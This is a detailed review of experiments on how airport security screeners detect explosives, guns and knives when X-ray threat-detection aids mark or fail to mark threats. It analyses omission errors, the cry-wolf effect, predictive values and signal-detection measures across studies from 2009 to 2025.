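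The 2021 paper compares this result with a 2009 experiment in which the psychologist Jason McCarley recorded eye movements during simulated baggage screening and told people to favour either speed or accuracy. When they favoured speed, they made fewer and briefer fixations (pauses during which the eye takes in detail) and more often failed to look at the threat. They were also worse at detecting threats they had not looked at directly. But once they had looked directly at a threat, they were about as likely to recognise it as when they favoured accuracy.

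If an aid shortens a search in the same way, its omission errors should mostly involve threats that the screener never looked at. Eye tracking could test this by separating threats that people never fixated from threats they fixated but failed to recognise. The result would help in choosing a remedy. In an earlier experiment, *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search for knives over five sessions. Participants improved only because they got better at recognising the knives, and their scanning did not become more effective. Practice of that kind would do little to help a screener who stops searching too soon.

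In two experiments with other kinds of images, showing people which parts they had already looked at did not help. Rieger and colleagues recommend training screeners to search the entire bag even when they feel rushed, but they did not test such training.

### No published gaze data on screeners using automated marks

Goh recorded the eye movements of people working with marks, but they were not professional screeners. No published study appears to have done the same with professional screeners, so there is no eye-movement evidence yet on whether they search less of a bag when the aid reports no threat.

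Some studies have examined how screeners search bags without such marks. In *Visual Search in Airport-Security Screening*, screeners tended to search images systematically, while students searched more at random. A systematic routine might keep screeners from stopping early, so results from novices may not apply to them. *Detection of terrorist threats in air passenger luggage* (Liu, Gale and Song, 2010) also compared the eye movements of novices and screeners, using 30 images. A study reported by the Australian university QUT (2024) tracked the gaze of 39 screeners during their normal work at an international airport. It focused on how they solve problems, for example by changing the appearance of an image or consulting colleagues.

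CASRA has already run an experiment that could fill the gap. According to its *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), the centre tracked the eyes of airport security officers as they screened cabin bags with and without an automated prohibited item detection system (APIDS), which highlights guns and knives. One measure is how long officers look at a threat in each condition. CASRA promised to publish the findings after the analysis, but its news page listed none up to June 2026. Looking time on marked threats would mainly show how marks help. To understand omission errors, it would be important to know how often officers look at threats the software leaves unmarked, and how often they look at the same threats when working without it.

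## Explosives alarms of different reliability with airport screeners (2018 and 2020)

Two studies gave working screeners explosives alarms and counted the bombs they stopped, instead of recording where they looked. Both used complete bombs, whose parts a trained screener can recognise, and bare explosives, which are only the charge and often look like a harmless lump of organic material on an X-ray image. An attacker could carry a bare explosive through the checkpoint and add the other parts afterwards.

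### Experienced and newer screeners

Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared screening without an aid, with on-screen alarm resolution, and with automated decision in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without help, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year's experience improved substantially at detecting both. The two groups also differed in their familiarity with automated aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

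Screeners and software together detected explosives best under automated decision. Automated decision sent slightly more harmless bags to secondary search, an increase Hättenschwiler and colleagues judged acceptable for an airport. Screeners often overruled correct alarms on bare explosives under on-screen resolution.

The software in that study analysed a single view of each bag. Aviation authorities wanted to know whether screeners would also dismiss alarms from the multi-view systems that airports more commonly use, and researchers wanted to know whether fewer false alarms would help.

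### Three simulated systems

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) studied these questions with 122 screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. (Later papers spell Hügli's name Huegli.) The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives in images showing each bag from two angles. Red frames marked possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each alarm was true.

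Hügli's summary in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes the three simulated systems. The state-of-the-art system resembled equipment then in use. The second had a lower false alarm rate but also a lower hit rate. The third, a risk-based system, represented state-of-the-art software that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

| | State-of-the-art | Low false alarm rate | Risk-based |
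|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| d′ of the system alone (calculated) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| Compliance | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The third row is the positive predictive value, the probability that a marked bag contains an explosive. It depends on how common explosives are as well as on the software. The values in the table imply that about 9% of the images contained an explosive, and the row of correct decisions is based on that estimate.

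Accuracy is a poor guide to how well an aid performs. The risk-based system makes more correct decisions than the state-of-the-art one, although it marks only a fifth of the explosives. Software that never raised an alarm would be right on 91% of the images. Hügli and colleagues concluded that d′ and predictive value together describe an aid better than accuracy does.

### Half the true alarms on bare explosives

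The screeners stopped between 79 and 88% of the complete bombs and felt confident about them. Bare explosives were much harder to find, and the two systems with a high d′ helped a lot with these. But with the state-of-the-art system, screeners cleared about half of the bare explosives that the software had correctly marked, so together they caught fewer than the software would have caught alone.

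Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. They also report that compliance followed predictive value, with screeners stopping 48% of the marked bags when half the alarms were true and about 30% when three in ten were. This second result is weak evidence for the same reason as in the experiments with guns and knives. A perfect screener who ignored the frames would have stopped nearly the same shares of marked bags, 50% with one system and 30% with the other two.

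The true alarms that screeners dismissed are better evidence for the cry-wolf account. According to CASRA, screeners ignored them especially with the system that raised the most false alarms. But that system also marked explosives that the second one missed, and those may have been harder to judge. A screener might also look carefully at the area the software framed, mistake the explosive for something like a block of cheese and clear the bag, no matter how rarely the software had been wrong before.

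The screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. They cleared most of the state-of-the-art system's false alarms, and stopped about as many harmless bags with it as with the other two systems. All three systems raised the screeners' false alarm rate only slightly above the unaided level, so few extra harmless bags would hold up the queue.

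### Complete bombs without a frame

The hit rates for complete bombs also limit how many omission errors the screeners can have made. The risk-based system left 79 of every 100 complete bombs unmarked. The screeners missed at most 21 in 100 overall, so even if every bomb they missed was unmarked, they missed no more than 27% of the unmarked bombs. The same reasoning gives a maximum of about 54% for the system with few false alarms, which marked 61% of complete bombs. It gives no maximum below 100% for the state-of-the-art system, which left only about 14 in 100 unmarked.

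Excess misses were probably few with the risk-based system too. Hügli and colleagues found that aids helped only a little where unaided performance was high, as it was for complete bombs. Suppose screeners find 80 of 100 such bombs both with and without the aid. Without it, they would miss about four of the 21 bombs that it marks. Even if the aid's frames led them to find all four, they would miss only four more of the other 79 bombs than they would without the aid, an excess of 5 percentage points.

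This is some of the better evidence that professionals can keep finding bombs the software leaves unmarked. However, it comes from the risk-based system, where the absence of a frame was the weakest evidence that a bag was safe. In the experiment, the absence of a frame lowered the chance of an explosive from 9% to about 7.6% with that system, and to about 1.7% with the state-of-the-art one. Screeners had far more reason to relax with the state-of-the-art system, but its hit rates can't be used to assess omission errors.

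The bombs also do not resemble those that are hardest to detect. In a later experiment with bombs hidden inside electronic devices, screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs when the device lay in a tray and 82% when it lay in a bag.

The system doesn't mark guns and knives either. Huegli and colleagues (2022) cite the 2020 experiment as evidence that such systems affect only the detection of explosives, so the absence of a frame doesn't seem to have made screeners less alert to weapons. Perhaps they knew that a missing frame didn't mean a bag was free of weapons.

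### Why most alarms are false and nearly every silence is right

Explosives were much more common in the experiment than at an airport. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% of the images at a checkpoint contain explosives, nearly all of them projected or simulated. The table shows how the state-of-the-art system would perform on 10,000 bags at a prevalence of 1%, assuming it marks projected bombs as often as real ones.

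| | Alarm | No alarm | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| No explosive | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,066 | 7,934 | 10,000 |
| Share with an explosive | 1 in 24 | 1 in 567 | 1 in 100 |

About 4% of the alarms are true, compared with 30% in the experiment, even though the software has the same sensitivity and specificity. Of the bags that raise no alarm, 99.8% contain no explosive (the negative predictive value). At a prevalence of 2%, about 8% of the alarms are true, and one in 281 bags that raise no alarm contains an explosive.

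A screener who views 1,000 of these images encounters about 200 false alarms, nine true alarms, and one or two explosives that the software has not marked. From the daily false alarms, the screener learns that a frame usually means nothing. The screener has few chances to learn that an unmarked image can contain an explosive, and gets no correction at the time after clearing an unmarked real bomb. This experience encourages screeners to doubt the software's alarms but still trust it when it marks nothing.

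*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), an article for defence programme managers, traces this problem to the measures people use. Developers judge a system by its hit and false alarm rates, which stay the same whether threats are common or rare. Operators experience its predictive value, which falls sharply when threats are rare, and some respond by ignoring the system or switching it off. A National Academies report on explosives detection for checked baggage raised a similar concern, that screeners had come to expect every alarm to have a harmless cause.

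Even if better software lowered the false alarm rate to 5% with the same hit rate, the predictive value would be only about 15% at a prevalence of 1%. To reach 50%, the system would have to mark fewer than nine in every 1,000 harmless bags.

The alarms are still useful. With the state-of-the-art system, an alarm makes the odds of an explosive 4.3 times higher (86% divided by 20%), and the absence of an alarm makes them 5.7 times lower (80% divided by 14%), whatever the prevalence. A one-in-24 chance of a bomb is ample reason to open a bag, so a screener who dismisses an alarm because it is probably false is making a mistake.

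### The best possible use of an imperfect aid

How far should a person's judgement move when the aid raises an alarm or stays silent? Signal detection theory has an answer, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared with what people do. One of their models, the contingent criterion model, assumes that a person demands less evidence after an alarm and more after a silence. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold is

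β = (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability of a target given the aid's response. β states how many times more likely the evidence must be with a target present than without one before the person should answer "yes". If p is 0.07 after a "no" from the aid, the person should require evidence that is about 13 times more likely with a target present.

The task used images of random dots instead of baggage. Across three experiments, 113 volunteers judged whether each image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew this figure and learned after each image whether they had been right. With orange counted as the target, their hit rate was about 82% and their false alarm rate about 14% without the aid, compared with about 90% and 9% with it. They would have done even better by always copying the aid.

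These volunteers shifted their criterion in the right direction after each response from the aid, but only about half as far as would be optimal under the model. They therefore relied too little on both its "yes" and its "no" responses. Two of the experiments also gave volunteers a number for the strength of the aid's evidence, but this brought no detectable benefit.

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people searching for knives also fell short of the ideal. Their performance came closest to that of someone who defers to the aid half the time, and it stayed similar when the researchers changed how common knives were or the timing of the aid's judgement. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people use a nearly useless aid almost as well as theory allows, but fall further short of the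 ideal as the aid improves.

Ideal use of the system has an uncomfortable consequence for omission errors. The invented screener from the first section catches 80% of threats and stops 10% of harmless bags. Suppose that all the threats are explosives, that this screener has the state-of-the-art system, and that people find the bombs it misses no harder to detect than other bombs. If the screener uses alarms and their absence as well as theory allows, and weighs misses against needless searches as before, the results are as follows.

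| | Bombs stopped | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80% | 10% |
| With the aid, after an alarm | 94% | 28% |
| With the aid, after no alarm | 51% | 2% |
| With the aid, all bags | 88% | 7% |

The ideal screener misses 49% of the unmarked bombs, compared with 20% without the aid. The aid causes this 29-point excess, but it also helps the screener catch more bombs in total and stop fewer harmless bags. A large excess therefore doesn't prove that people are using an aid carelessly, because using it well also causes some excess misses.

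Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how attackers choose their bombs. The calculation assumes that the software misses 14 of every 100 bombs at random. An attacker who learned which bombs it tends to miss could bring only those, and the screener would then find half of them instead of four in five. Airports may therefore reasonably prefer screeners who trust the absence of an alarm less than theory recommends.

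### Sending every marked bag to secondary search

Automated decision removes the cry-wolf problem at the X-ray machine because the screener can no longer dismiss an alarm. For bare explosives, the gain could be very large. With the state-of-the-art system, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms and so missed roughly 43 of every 100 bare explosives. The software failed to mark only about 14 of every 100. Even if screeners missed all of those, omission errors would cause about a third as many misses as dismissed alarms did.

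A false alarm rate of 20% would send a fifth of harmless bags to secondary search, which CASRA calls impractical. It cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could test about 5% of bags for explosive traces without additional staff. CASRA says that most countries with explosives detection systems already use automated decision, and that some multi-view systems with newer software now have hit rates above 80% and false alarm rates below 10%.

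Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions whenever the predictive value is below 0.5, which at checkpoint prevalence is true of practically any system in use. CASRA's version is to tell screeners to send every marked bag to secondary search, which is effectively automated decision carried out by people. A set procedure for judging alarms on screen might be a compromise. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) suggested in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that three-dimensional images of checked bags could improve detection, but their paper was not peer reviewed.

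Another option is to grade the alarms. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a study of subway security, compared a simple "danger" or "safe" signal with four levels of warning. In the study, sensitivity with the graded warnings rose as the aid's reliability went from 70% to 80%, then fell at 90%, while with the simple signal it rose throughout. Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so the pattern could easily be chance. Even so, this result and Bartlett and McCarley's give little reason to expect much from graded alarms when the software is good.

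Automated decision does not help with a bomb that raises no alarm, so every explosive that still gets past the X-ray machine is an omission error. The software limits how many there can be. The system with few false alarms, which an airport might adopt to keep searches manageable, leaves 40 of every 100 explosives unmarked, compared with 14 for the state-of-the-art system. If the absence of a frame makes screeners miss ten more of every 100 unmarked explosives, they miss four more of every 100 explosives overall with the first system and between one and two more with the second.

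Automated decision may also make those explosives harder to find. Marked bags go to secondary search whatever the screener decides, so the screener's judgement about explosives matters only for unmarked bags. In the worked example, explosives are over five times rarer in those bags (one in 567 instead of one in 100), and people miss targets more often when targets are rarer. It is an open question whether this happens with screeners who must keep searching the same bags for guns and knives. CASRA insists that screeners keep looking for bombs too, because explosives systems miss some that only a person can detect.

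Some procedures would remove even that check. In the subway study, "automated decision" meant that the software hid every image it classed as safe and showed a person only the suspect ones. Participants with the 90% reliable aid trusted this arrangement most. If such an aid is right equally often on bags with and without a threat, it hides one threat in ten, and nobody looks at those bags. Airports may be moving in a similar direction. The manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that European certification of its software for detecting prohibited items clears the way for "alarm-only screening" at checkpoints.

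## Explosives the system did not mark inside electronic devices (2022)

The complete bombs in Hügli's 2020 experiment were ones that trained screeners usually find, so an aid that failed to mark them could do little harm. Two years later the same group tested bombs that screeners find hard. Huegli and colleagues put every test item, whether bomb, gun or knife, inside an electronic device, and screeners missed most of the bombs that the aid left unmarked. The researchers concluded that the screeners had "over-relied" on the aid. That is a claim about cause, and the experiment's own figures allow a partial test of it. (The journal dates the final version 2023, and Huegli and colleagues cite it by that year in later work.)

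Most airports make passengers take electronics out of their bags, because objects that overlap in an X-ray image are harder to judge. European rules let passengers leave devices in the bag if the airport uses a multi-view explosives detection system of Standard C2. Leaving them in speeds up the queue but makes the screener's task harder. Huegli's team ran the experiment to advise airports on whether devices could stay in bags and whether screeners should judge the alarms themselves.

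### Three groups of screeners

The team tested 100 certified screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 98, after two people had received the same identification number by mistake. Their average age was 28, and almost half had less than a year's experience. Each screener joined one of three groups at random:

- the unaided group saw the devices in trays and had no aid (34 people)
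- the tray group saw the same trays with an aid
- the bag group saw the devices inside bags, also with an aid (64 people in the two aided groups together)

Screeners in the aided groups knew the aid's hit rate (75%) and false alarm rate (9%). Everyone practised on 56 images with feedback, then judged 384 without it. The aid never put a red frame on an image with a gun or a knife. The two aided groups saw the same mix of framed and unframed images.

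| Images | Number | With a frame | Without a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a device | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Gun or knife in a device | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Harmless, with a device | 48 | 34 | 14 |
| Harmless, without a device | 288 | 0 | 288 |
| All | 384 | 46 | 338 |

Across the whole test, a bomb was present in 26% of the images the aid framed and about 1% of those it did not. But the aid framed only images with a device, and it framed 34 of the 48 harmless devices. If we leave out the guns and knives, 26% of the framed devices contained a bomb, compared with 22% (four of 18) of the unframed ones. Once a screener had noticed a device, the presence or absence of a frame gave almost no further information about whether it contained a bomb.

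The screeners couldn't have known this at the start. Going by the rates they had been given, the absence of a frame lowered the odds of a bomb by a factor of 3.6, so trusting it was reasonable. A screener who worked out during the test that threats appeared only in devices would have had good reason to stop trusting it.

### What the screeners stopped

| | Unaided group | Tray group | Bag group |
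|---|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs stopped | | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs stopped | | 40% | 18% |
| All 16 bombs stopped (calculated) | below 54% | about 54% | about 39% |
| Harmless images with a frame stopped | | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless images without a frame stopped | | 9% | 3% |
| All harmless images stopped (calculated) | about 5% | about 9% | about 4% |

The omission rate was therefore 60% in the tray group and 82% in the bag group. Screeners may have failed to recognise more bombs than these rates suggest, because stopping an image with a bomb counted as a hit even if they stopped it for another reason. If the tray group stopped 9% of images for reasons unrelated to a bomb, they recognised about 34% of the unmarked bombs rather than 40%.

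Screeners also cleared 42% of the correctly marked bombs in trays and 54% of those in bags. Most of the bombs they missed were ones the aid had marked. Of the 16 bombs, the average screener in the tray group missed about five marked ones and between two and three unmarked ones. In the bag group, the averages were about six and a half marked and just over three unmarked. In both groups, screeners using the aid caught far fewer than the 75% of bombs that the aid had marked.

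The screeners used their own judgment on the items the system framed. They cleared about nine in ten of the false alarms and stopped marked bombs several times as often as marked harmless devices. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence against complacency, meaning a failure to check what the aid reports. Their account of the unmarked bombs is less consistent. They blame over-reliance for the misses but also call high reliance rational, because nearly all the images without a frame contained no bomb.

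### The claim of over-reliance

Huegli and colleagues expected more omission errors in bags than in trays. They reasoned that when a bomb is hard to see, screeners can't tell that the aid has missed it, so they keep relying on the aid. But a screener who can't recognise a bomb the aid has missed would also miss it without the aid, so omission errors would rise with difficulty even if screeners ignored the aid.

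The tray group allows a better test, because the unaided group saw the same 16 bombs in the same trays. Huegli and colleagues show the unaided group's hit rate only in a chart, but they report that it was significantly lower than the tray group's 54%. The unaided group therefore missed more than 46% of the 16 bombs. If the four unmarked bombs were as hard to detect as the other 12, the tray group's miss rate on those four was less than 14 percentage points higher than the unaided group's (60 minus 46).

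The true figure is probably smaller. For groups of about 30 people whose scores vary as much as the tray group's did, a difference has to be around eight points to be statistically significant. That puts the unaided hit rate at about 45% or lower and the excess at five points or less, and it could easily be zero. On this estimate, at least 11 of every 12 omission errors in the tray group were misses that screeners would have made anyway.

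The false alarms also suggest that the lack of a frame did not reassure screeners. If it had, the tray group should have stopped fewer unframed harmless images than people working without an aid. The group stopped 9% of these images, compared with an unaided rate of about 5%, which is implied by Huegli and colleagues' statement that the aid nearly doubled the false alarm rate for trays. The tray group seems to have been more suspicious of these images, perhaps because the frames kept reminding its members that devices might hold explosives.

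This extra suspicion should also have led them to catch more of the unmarked bombs, but there is no sign that it did, so some harm from the aid could be hidden in the comparison. Another possibility is that the four unmarked bombs were harder to detect than the rest. It would have been realistic for the experts who placed the frames to leave unmarked the bombs that real software tends to miss.

The result depends a great deal on which four bombs went unmarked. Each screener could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and one unusually easy or difficult bomb could move the group's average by many points. Huegli and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66% for the omission rate in trays. The interval reflects how much the screeners differed, but not how much the result might have changed with another four bombs.

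The researchers could settle most of this with data they already have. The unaided group of 34 people also judged the four bombs that had no frame in the tray group, for a total of about 136 judgements. Subtracting its miss rate on those bombs from 60% would give the excess misses without any assumption about difficulty.

Another check for over-reliance is whether screeners who trusted the aid more missed more of the bombs it left unmarked. After the test, 59 of the aided screeners completed a 12-item questionnaire about trust. On images with a threat but no frame, the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.20, which was not significant. This is weak evidence against over-reliance, because each screener's score was based on too few bombs to measure any individual reliably, and that alone would shrink the correlation.

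### No unaided group for devices in bags

The 82% omission rate in bags is the most striking result in the experiment and the hardest to interpret, because no group saw devices in bags without an aid. Such a group would have been the only proper control, but it would not have matched any European checkpoint. Huegli and colleagues modelled their groups on arrangements that airports use, and European rules allow devices to stay in bags only where such an aid is running.

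Earlier work suggests that screeners would have missed many of these bombs anyway. In *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013) compared laptops screened separately with laptops left in bags. Screeners, who had no explosives aid, detected threats much better when the laptops were separate. Bombs were among the hardest threats to find, especially with the laptops in the bags. The harder images alone would therefore be expected to cause part of the rise in omission errors from 60% to 82%.

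The marked bombs give a rough upper limit on the excess. Screeners missed 54% of the marked bombs in bags, even with a frame around the right place. A frame is unlikely to make a bomb harder to find, so unaided screeners would presumably have missed at least 54%, and the excess would be at most 28 points. If the frames helped as much in bags as they seem to have helped in trays (13 points or more), unaided screeners would have missed at least 67%, and the excess would be at most about 15 points. Both limits again assume that marked and unmarked bombs were equally hard to find.

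These figures are compatible with an excess of 15 points, which would be serious. Moving the devices from trays to bags raised misses by 12 points for marked bombs and by 22 points for unmarked ones. Screeners may have relied more on the absence of a mark when the devices were harder to inspect, as Huegli and colleagues believe. Or the frames may have offset some of the added difficulty for marked bombs, in which case the increase for unmarked bombs shows its full effect.

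The difficulty of finding these bombs also explains why this experiment's results differ so much from those of others by the same group. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, for example, the aid also marked three-quarters of the bombs, but screeners found most of the unmarked ones.

### A stricter criterion or poorer discrimination

Reassurance from the aid should make screeners want more evidence before they stop a bag without a frame, while images that are hard to read should make them worse at telling bombs from harmless objects. Signal detection measures can help separate these two effects, but Huegli and colleagues did not calculate such measures. The figures below are calculated from the group averages, with false alarms taken from the harmless images that got the same kind of response from the aid.

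| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | d_a (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trays, no frame | 40% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Bags, no frame | 18% | 3% | 0.97 | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Trays, frame | 58% | 13% | 1.33 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Bags, frame | 46% | 8% | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On images without a frame, d′ was nearly the same for trays and bags, but the criterion was much higher for bags. Taken at face value, this suggests that screeners in the bag group missed more unmarked bombs mainly because they were more reluctant to stop a bag, and much less because they were worse at telling bombs from harmless devices.

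By the other sensitivity measure, which assumes a slope of 0.5, sensitivity in the bag group falls almost to zero. Making the tray group strict enough to cut its false alarm rate from 9% to 3%, with no loss of sensitivity, would lower its hit rate from 40% to about 21% if d′ is the right measure, but only to about 30% with a slope of 0.5. The bag group's actual hit rate was 18%, so greater caution accounts for between 10 and 19 points of the 22-point gap between the groups, depending on the measure.

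Sterchi and colleagues recommend testing slopes of 0.5 and 1 as lower and upper bounds. They caution that, at low sensitivity, a slope of 0.5 implies that an observer who stops bags readily enough would do worse than chance, stopping a larger share of harmless bags than of bags with a threat. The true slope therefore probably moves towards 1 as a task gets harder. Sensitivity in this experiment was low, so the correct answer may be closer to the one from d′, which assumes a slope of 1. Huegli and colleagues could estimate the slope from the confidence ratings their screeners gave after every image, which they have not yet analysed.

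The false alarm rates are a bigger problem. Every bomb was in a device, but 288 of the 302 harmless images without a frame contained no device. The false alarm rates of 9% and 3% therefore come almost entirely from images unlike those with bombs. The two groups also saw different mixes of images. The tray group's 288 images included 192 of bags, and the bag group's included 192 of trays. If trays without electronics are easy to clear, the bag group's low false alarm rate partly reflects easier images, and the criterion of 1.40 is too high.

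The framed images allow a cleaner comparison, because all the harmless ones contained a device in both groups. Here too d′ was almost the same for trays and bags, while the criterion rose from 0.46 for trays to 0.75 for bags, though the difference in false alarms behind this rise was not significant. So screeners seem to have wanted more evidence in bags even when the aid had raised an alarm, which means a missing alarm can't explain it. A more likely reason is that a device in a full bag rarely looks clearly suspicious or clearly harmless, and a screener who stopped every doubtful bag would stop a great many.

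The aid may still account for some of the stricter criterion on unframed images. The criterion rose about twice as much from trays to bags without a frame (0.60) as with one (0.29), as would be expected if screeners trusted the absence of a frame more in difficult images. But the unframed figures are the ones that the mix of images distorts.

### Guns and knives without a frame

Besides the four unmarked bombs, each screener saw 16 guns and 16 knives, and the system framed none of them. Screeners did not miss more of these weapons with the aid than without it, which is evidence against the idea that they search less of an image when it has no frame. They detected guns and knives well in all three groups, and knives slightly better in bags than in trays, which surprised the researchers.

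The tray group also took about as long as the unaided group on harmless images, most of which had no frame, so the aid does not seem to have shortened searches. In Rieger's experiment with novices, a green "no threat" signal shortened searches, but that signal covered every kind of threat. Huegli's screeners had to look for weapons whatever the aid did, and about one unframed image in nine contained a threat of some kind, so they had good reason to keep looking.

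This makes it less likely that the omission errors happened because screeners stopped searching as soon as they saw no frame. But a screener could also have searched the whole image, found the device, been unsure about it, and decided it was harmless because it had no frame. That would lead screeners to miss bombs but not guns or knives, which have shapes that people recognise without help. The weapons were also easy enough to detect that a small drop in attention might not have shown in the results.

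### Instructions to screeners

Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports with Standard C2 systems let passengers leave devices in their bags, provided that every marked bag goes to secondary search. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had also found that this policy, called automated decision, improved detection. If screeners kept finding unmarked bombs at the same rate, automated decision would cut the share of bombs that pass the X-ray machine from 46% to 15% in trays and from 61% to about 20% in bags, based on the 2022 averages. The remaining misses would all be omission errors.

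To prevent these misses, Huegli and colleagues want screeners to keep inspecting every image carefully for bombs. Reminding them to do so would help if they had been trusting the aid too much. But the evidence from trays better fits the explanation that screeners looked at the device and saw nothing wrong with it, in which case a reminder would help less.

A more specific instruction might work, but with more false alarms and slower screening. Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 screeners, working without an aid, to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten of them hardly changed how often they stopped bags. The other 21 caught 71% of the threats they had not seen in training, compared with 58% when they worked as they would at a checkpoint. Eye tracking showed that they were no more likely to look at the threats, so the gain came from how they judged what they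 saw. Their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%, and their average time to correctly clear a harmless bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds.

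## Alarms on the wrong object (2025)

The 2022 experiment could not test miscues (frames on a harmless object when the real threat lies elsewhere), because its aid never placed a frame on an image that contained a gun or a knife. Huegli and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to test whether miscues from an aid that detects only explosives can make screeners worse at finding other threats. Their results also put an upper limit on how many unmarked bombs the screeners missed, although the researchers did not report that figure.

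### Thirty-two wrong alarms in three places

The team tested 112 certified screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 99, after dropping six with incomplete trials and seven with unusually low detection rates. Dropping the weakest performers raises the averages a little and could remove some of the people the aid hurt most.

Each screener judged 534 colour images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these, 24% contained a threat: 64 complete bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives, in proportions that matched the airport's own threat image projection.

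The aid framed 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also framed a harmless object in 32 of the 470 images without a bomb, a false alarm rate of 7%. These rates were the same for all three groups of screeners, which differed only in where the 32 false alarms fell.

| | False-alarm group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs with a frame | 48 of 64 | 48 of 64 | 48 of 64 |
| Harmless bags with a frame | 32 of 406 | 0 of 406 | 16 of 406 |
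| Gun images with a miscue | 0 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Knife images with a miscue | 0 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 8 of 32 |

The screeners knew both of the aid's rates. They also knew that a wrong frame could appear on a harmless bag or on one with a gun or knife elsewhere, but not how common each case was. They could learn something about this from 66 practice images with feedback, on which the aid made the same kinds of error as in the test, but at a false alarm rate of 7%, the practice would have included only about four wrong alarms.

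### Unmarked bombs

Screeners found 93% of all the bombs in the false-alarm group, 92% in the miscue group and 90% in the mixed group, and the differences were not significant. Huegli and colleagues point out that these rates are at least 15 points above the aid's own, so screeners must have found most of the bombs it missed. It is possible to be more exact. If H is the hit rate on all bombs, m the hit rate on marked bombs and u the hit rate on unmarked ones, then

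H = 0.75m + 0.25u

The value of u is lowest if screeners found every marked bomb (m = 1). In the false-alarm group, the average screener missed about four and a half of the 64 bombs. Even if all of those were among the 16 unmarked ones, the omission rate would be 28%.

| | False-alarm group | Miscue group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bombs found | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Unmarked bombs missed, if screeners found every marked one | 28% | 32% | 40% |
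| Unmarked bombs missed, if frames made no difference | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The true omission rates probably lie between the last two rows. If screeners missed just 3% of the marked bombs, the rate was 19% in the false-alarm group and 31% in the mixed group. The upper limits are also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the mixed group's hit rate reaches down to 88%, which would allow an omission rate of 48%.

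This is better evidence than the similar limit from the 2020 experiment, where the aid marked only a fifth of the explosives. Here the absence of a frame lowered the chance of a bomb from 12% to 3.5%, so the screeners had a real reason to relax, yet they still found at least 60% of the unmarked bombs. In 2022, screeners using an aid with the same hit rate missed 60 to 82% of the unmarked bombs, but those bombs were inside electronic devices.

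The results don't show how many of these misses the aid caused, because every group worked with it. As with the devices in bags in 2022, the excess due to the aid is probably no larger than the gap between the miss rates on unmarked and marked bombs. That gap is 28 to 40 points if screeners found every marked bomb, and it shrinks by four points for each percentage point of marked bombs they missed. The results are consistent with an excess of 10 or 15 points, or with none.

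Huegli and colleagues keep their data private for security reasons but offer aggregated figures on request. Each group's hit rate on the 16 unmarked bombs would give an actual omission rate in place of the limits above.

They also argue that screeners "cannot become complacent" when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. That may be true for alarms, but screeners could still become complacent about images without a frame, since 438 of those 454 images (96%) contained no bomb.

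### Fewer knives found

Screeners in the miscue and mixed groups found fewer knives than those in the false-alarm group. The difference was about eight percentage points, or two to three knives per person. The pattern for guns was weaker and harder to explain. The mixed group found fewer guns than the false-alarm group, but the miscue group did not. Huegli and colleagues had expected miscues to affect guns less, because guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape.

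The experiment had no screeners without an aid, but the false-alarm group is a reasonable stand-in for them. In 2022, an explosives aid that put wrong frames only on harmless images did not change how well screeners detected guns and knives. If that held here too, the eight points come from frames in bags with weapons.

The eight-point loss is an average over all 32 knives, and it understates the loss on knives with a frame elsewhere in the bag. The miscue group had only 16 of these. If a miscue does harm only in the bag where it appears, the group lost about 16 points on those knives. The same calculation gives about 32 points for the mixed group, which had eight miscued knives, so a miscue would have done twice as much harm there.

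Huegli and colleagues suggest that the mixed group struggled because a wrong frame came with a weapon only half the time. In the miscue group a wrong frame always came with a gun or a knife, so screeners may have learned to look for another object whenever they rejected a frame. The mixed group may also have contained slightly weaker screeners. It had the lowest hit rate on bombs as well, where all three groups had the same help, and Huegli and colleagues report no pre-test that would show whether the groups started out equal. With about 33 people in each, chance could produce differences of a few points.

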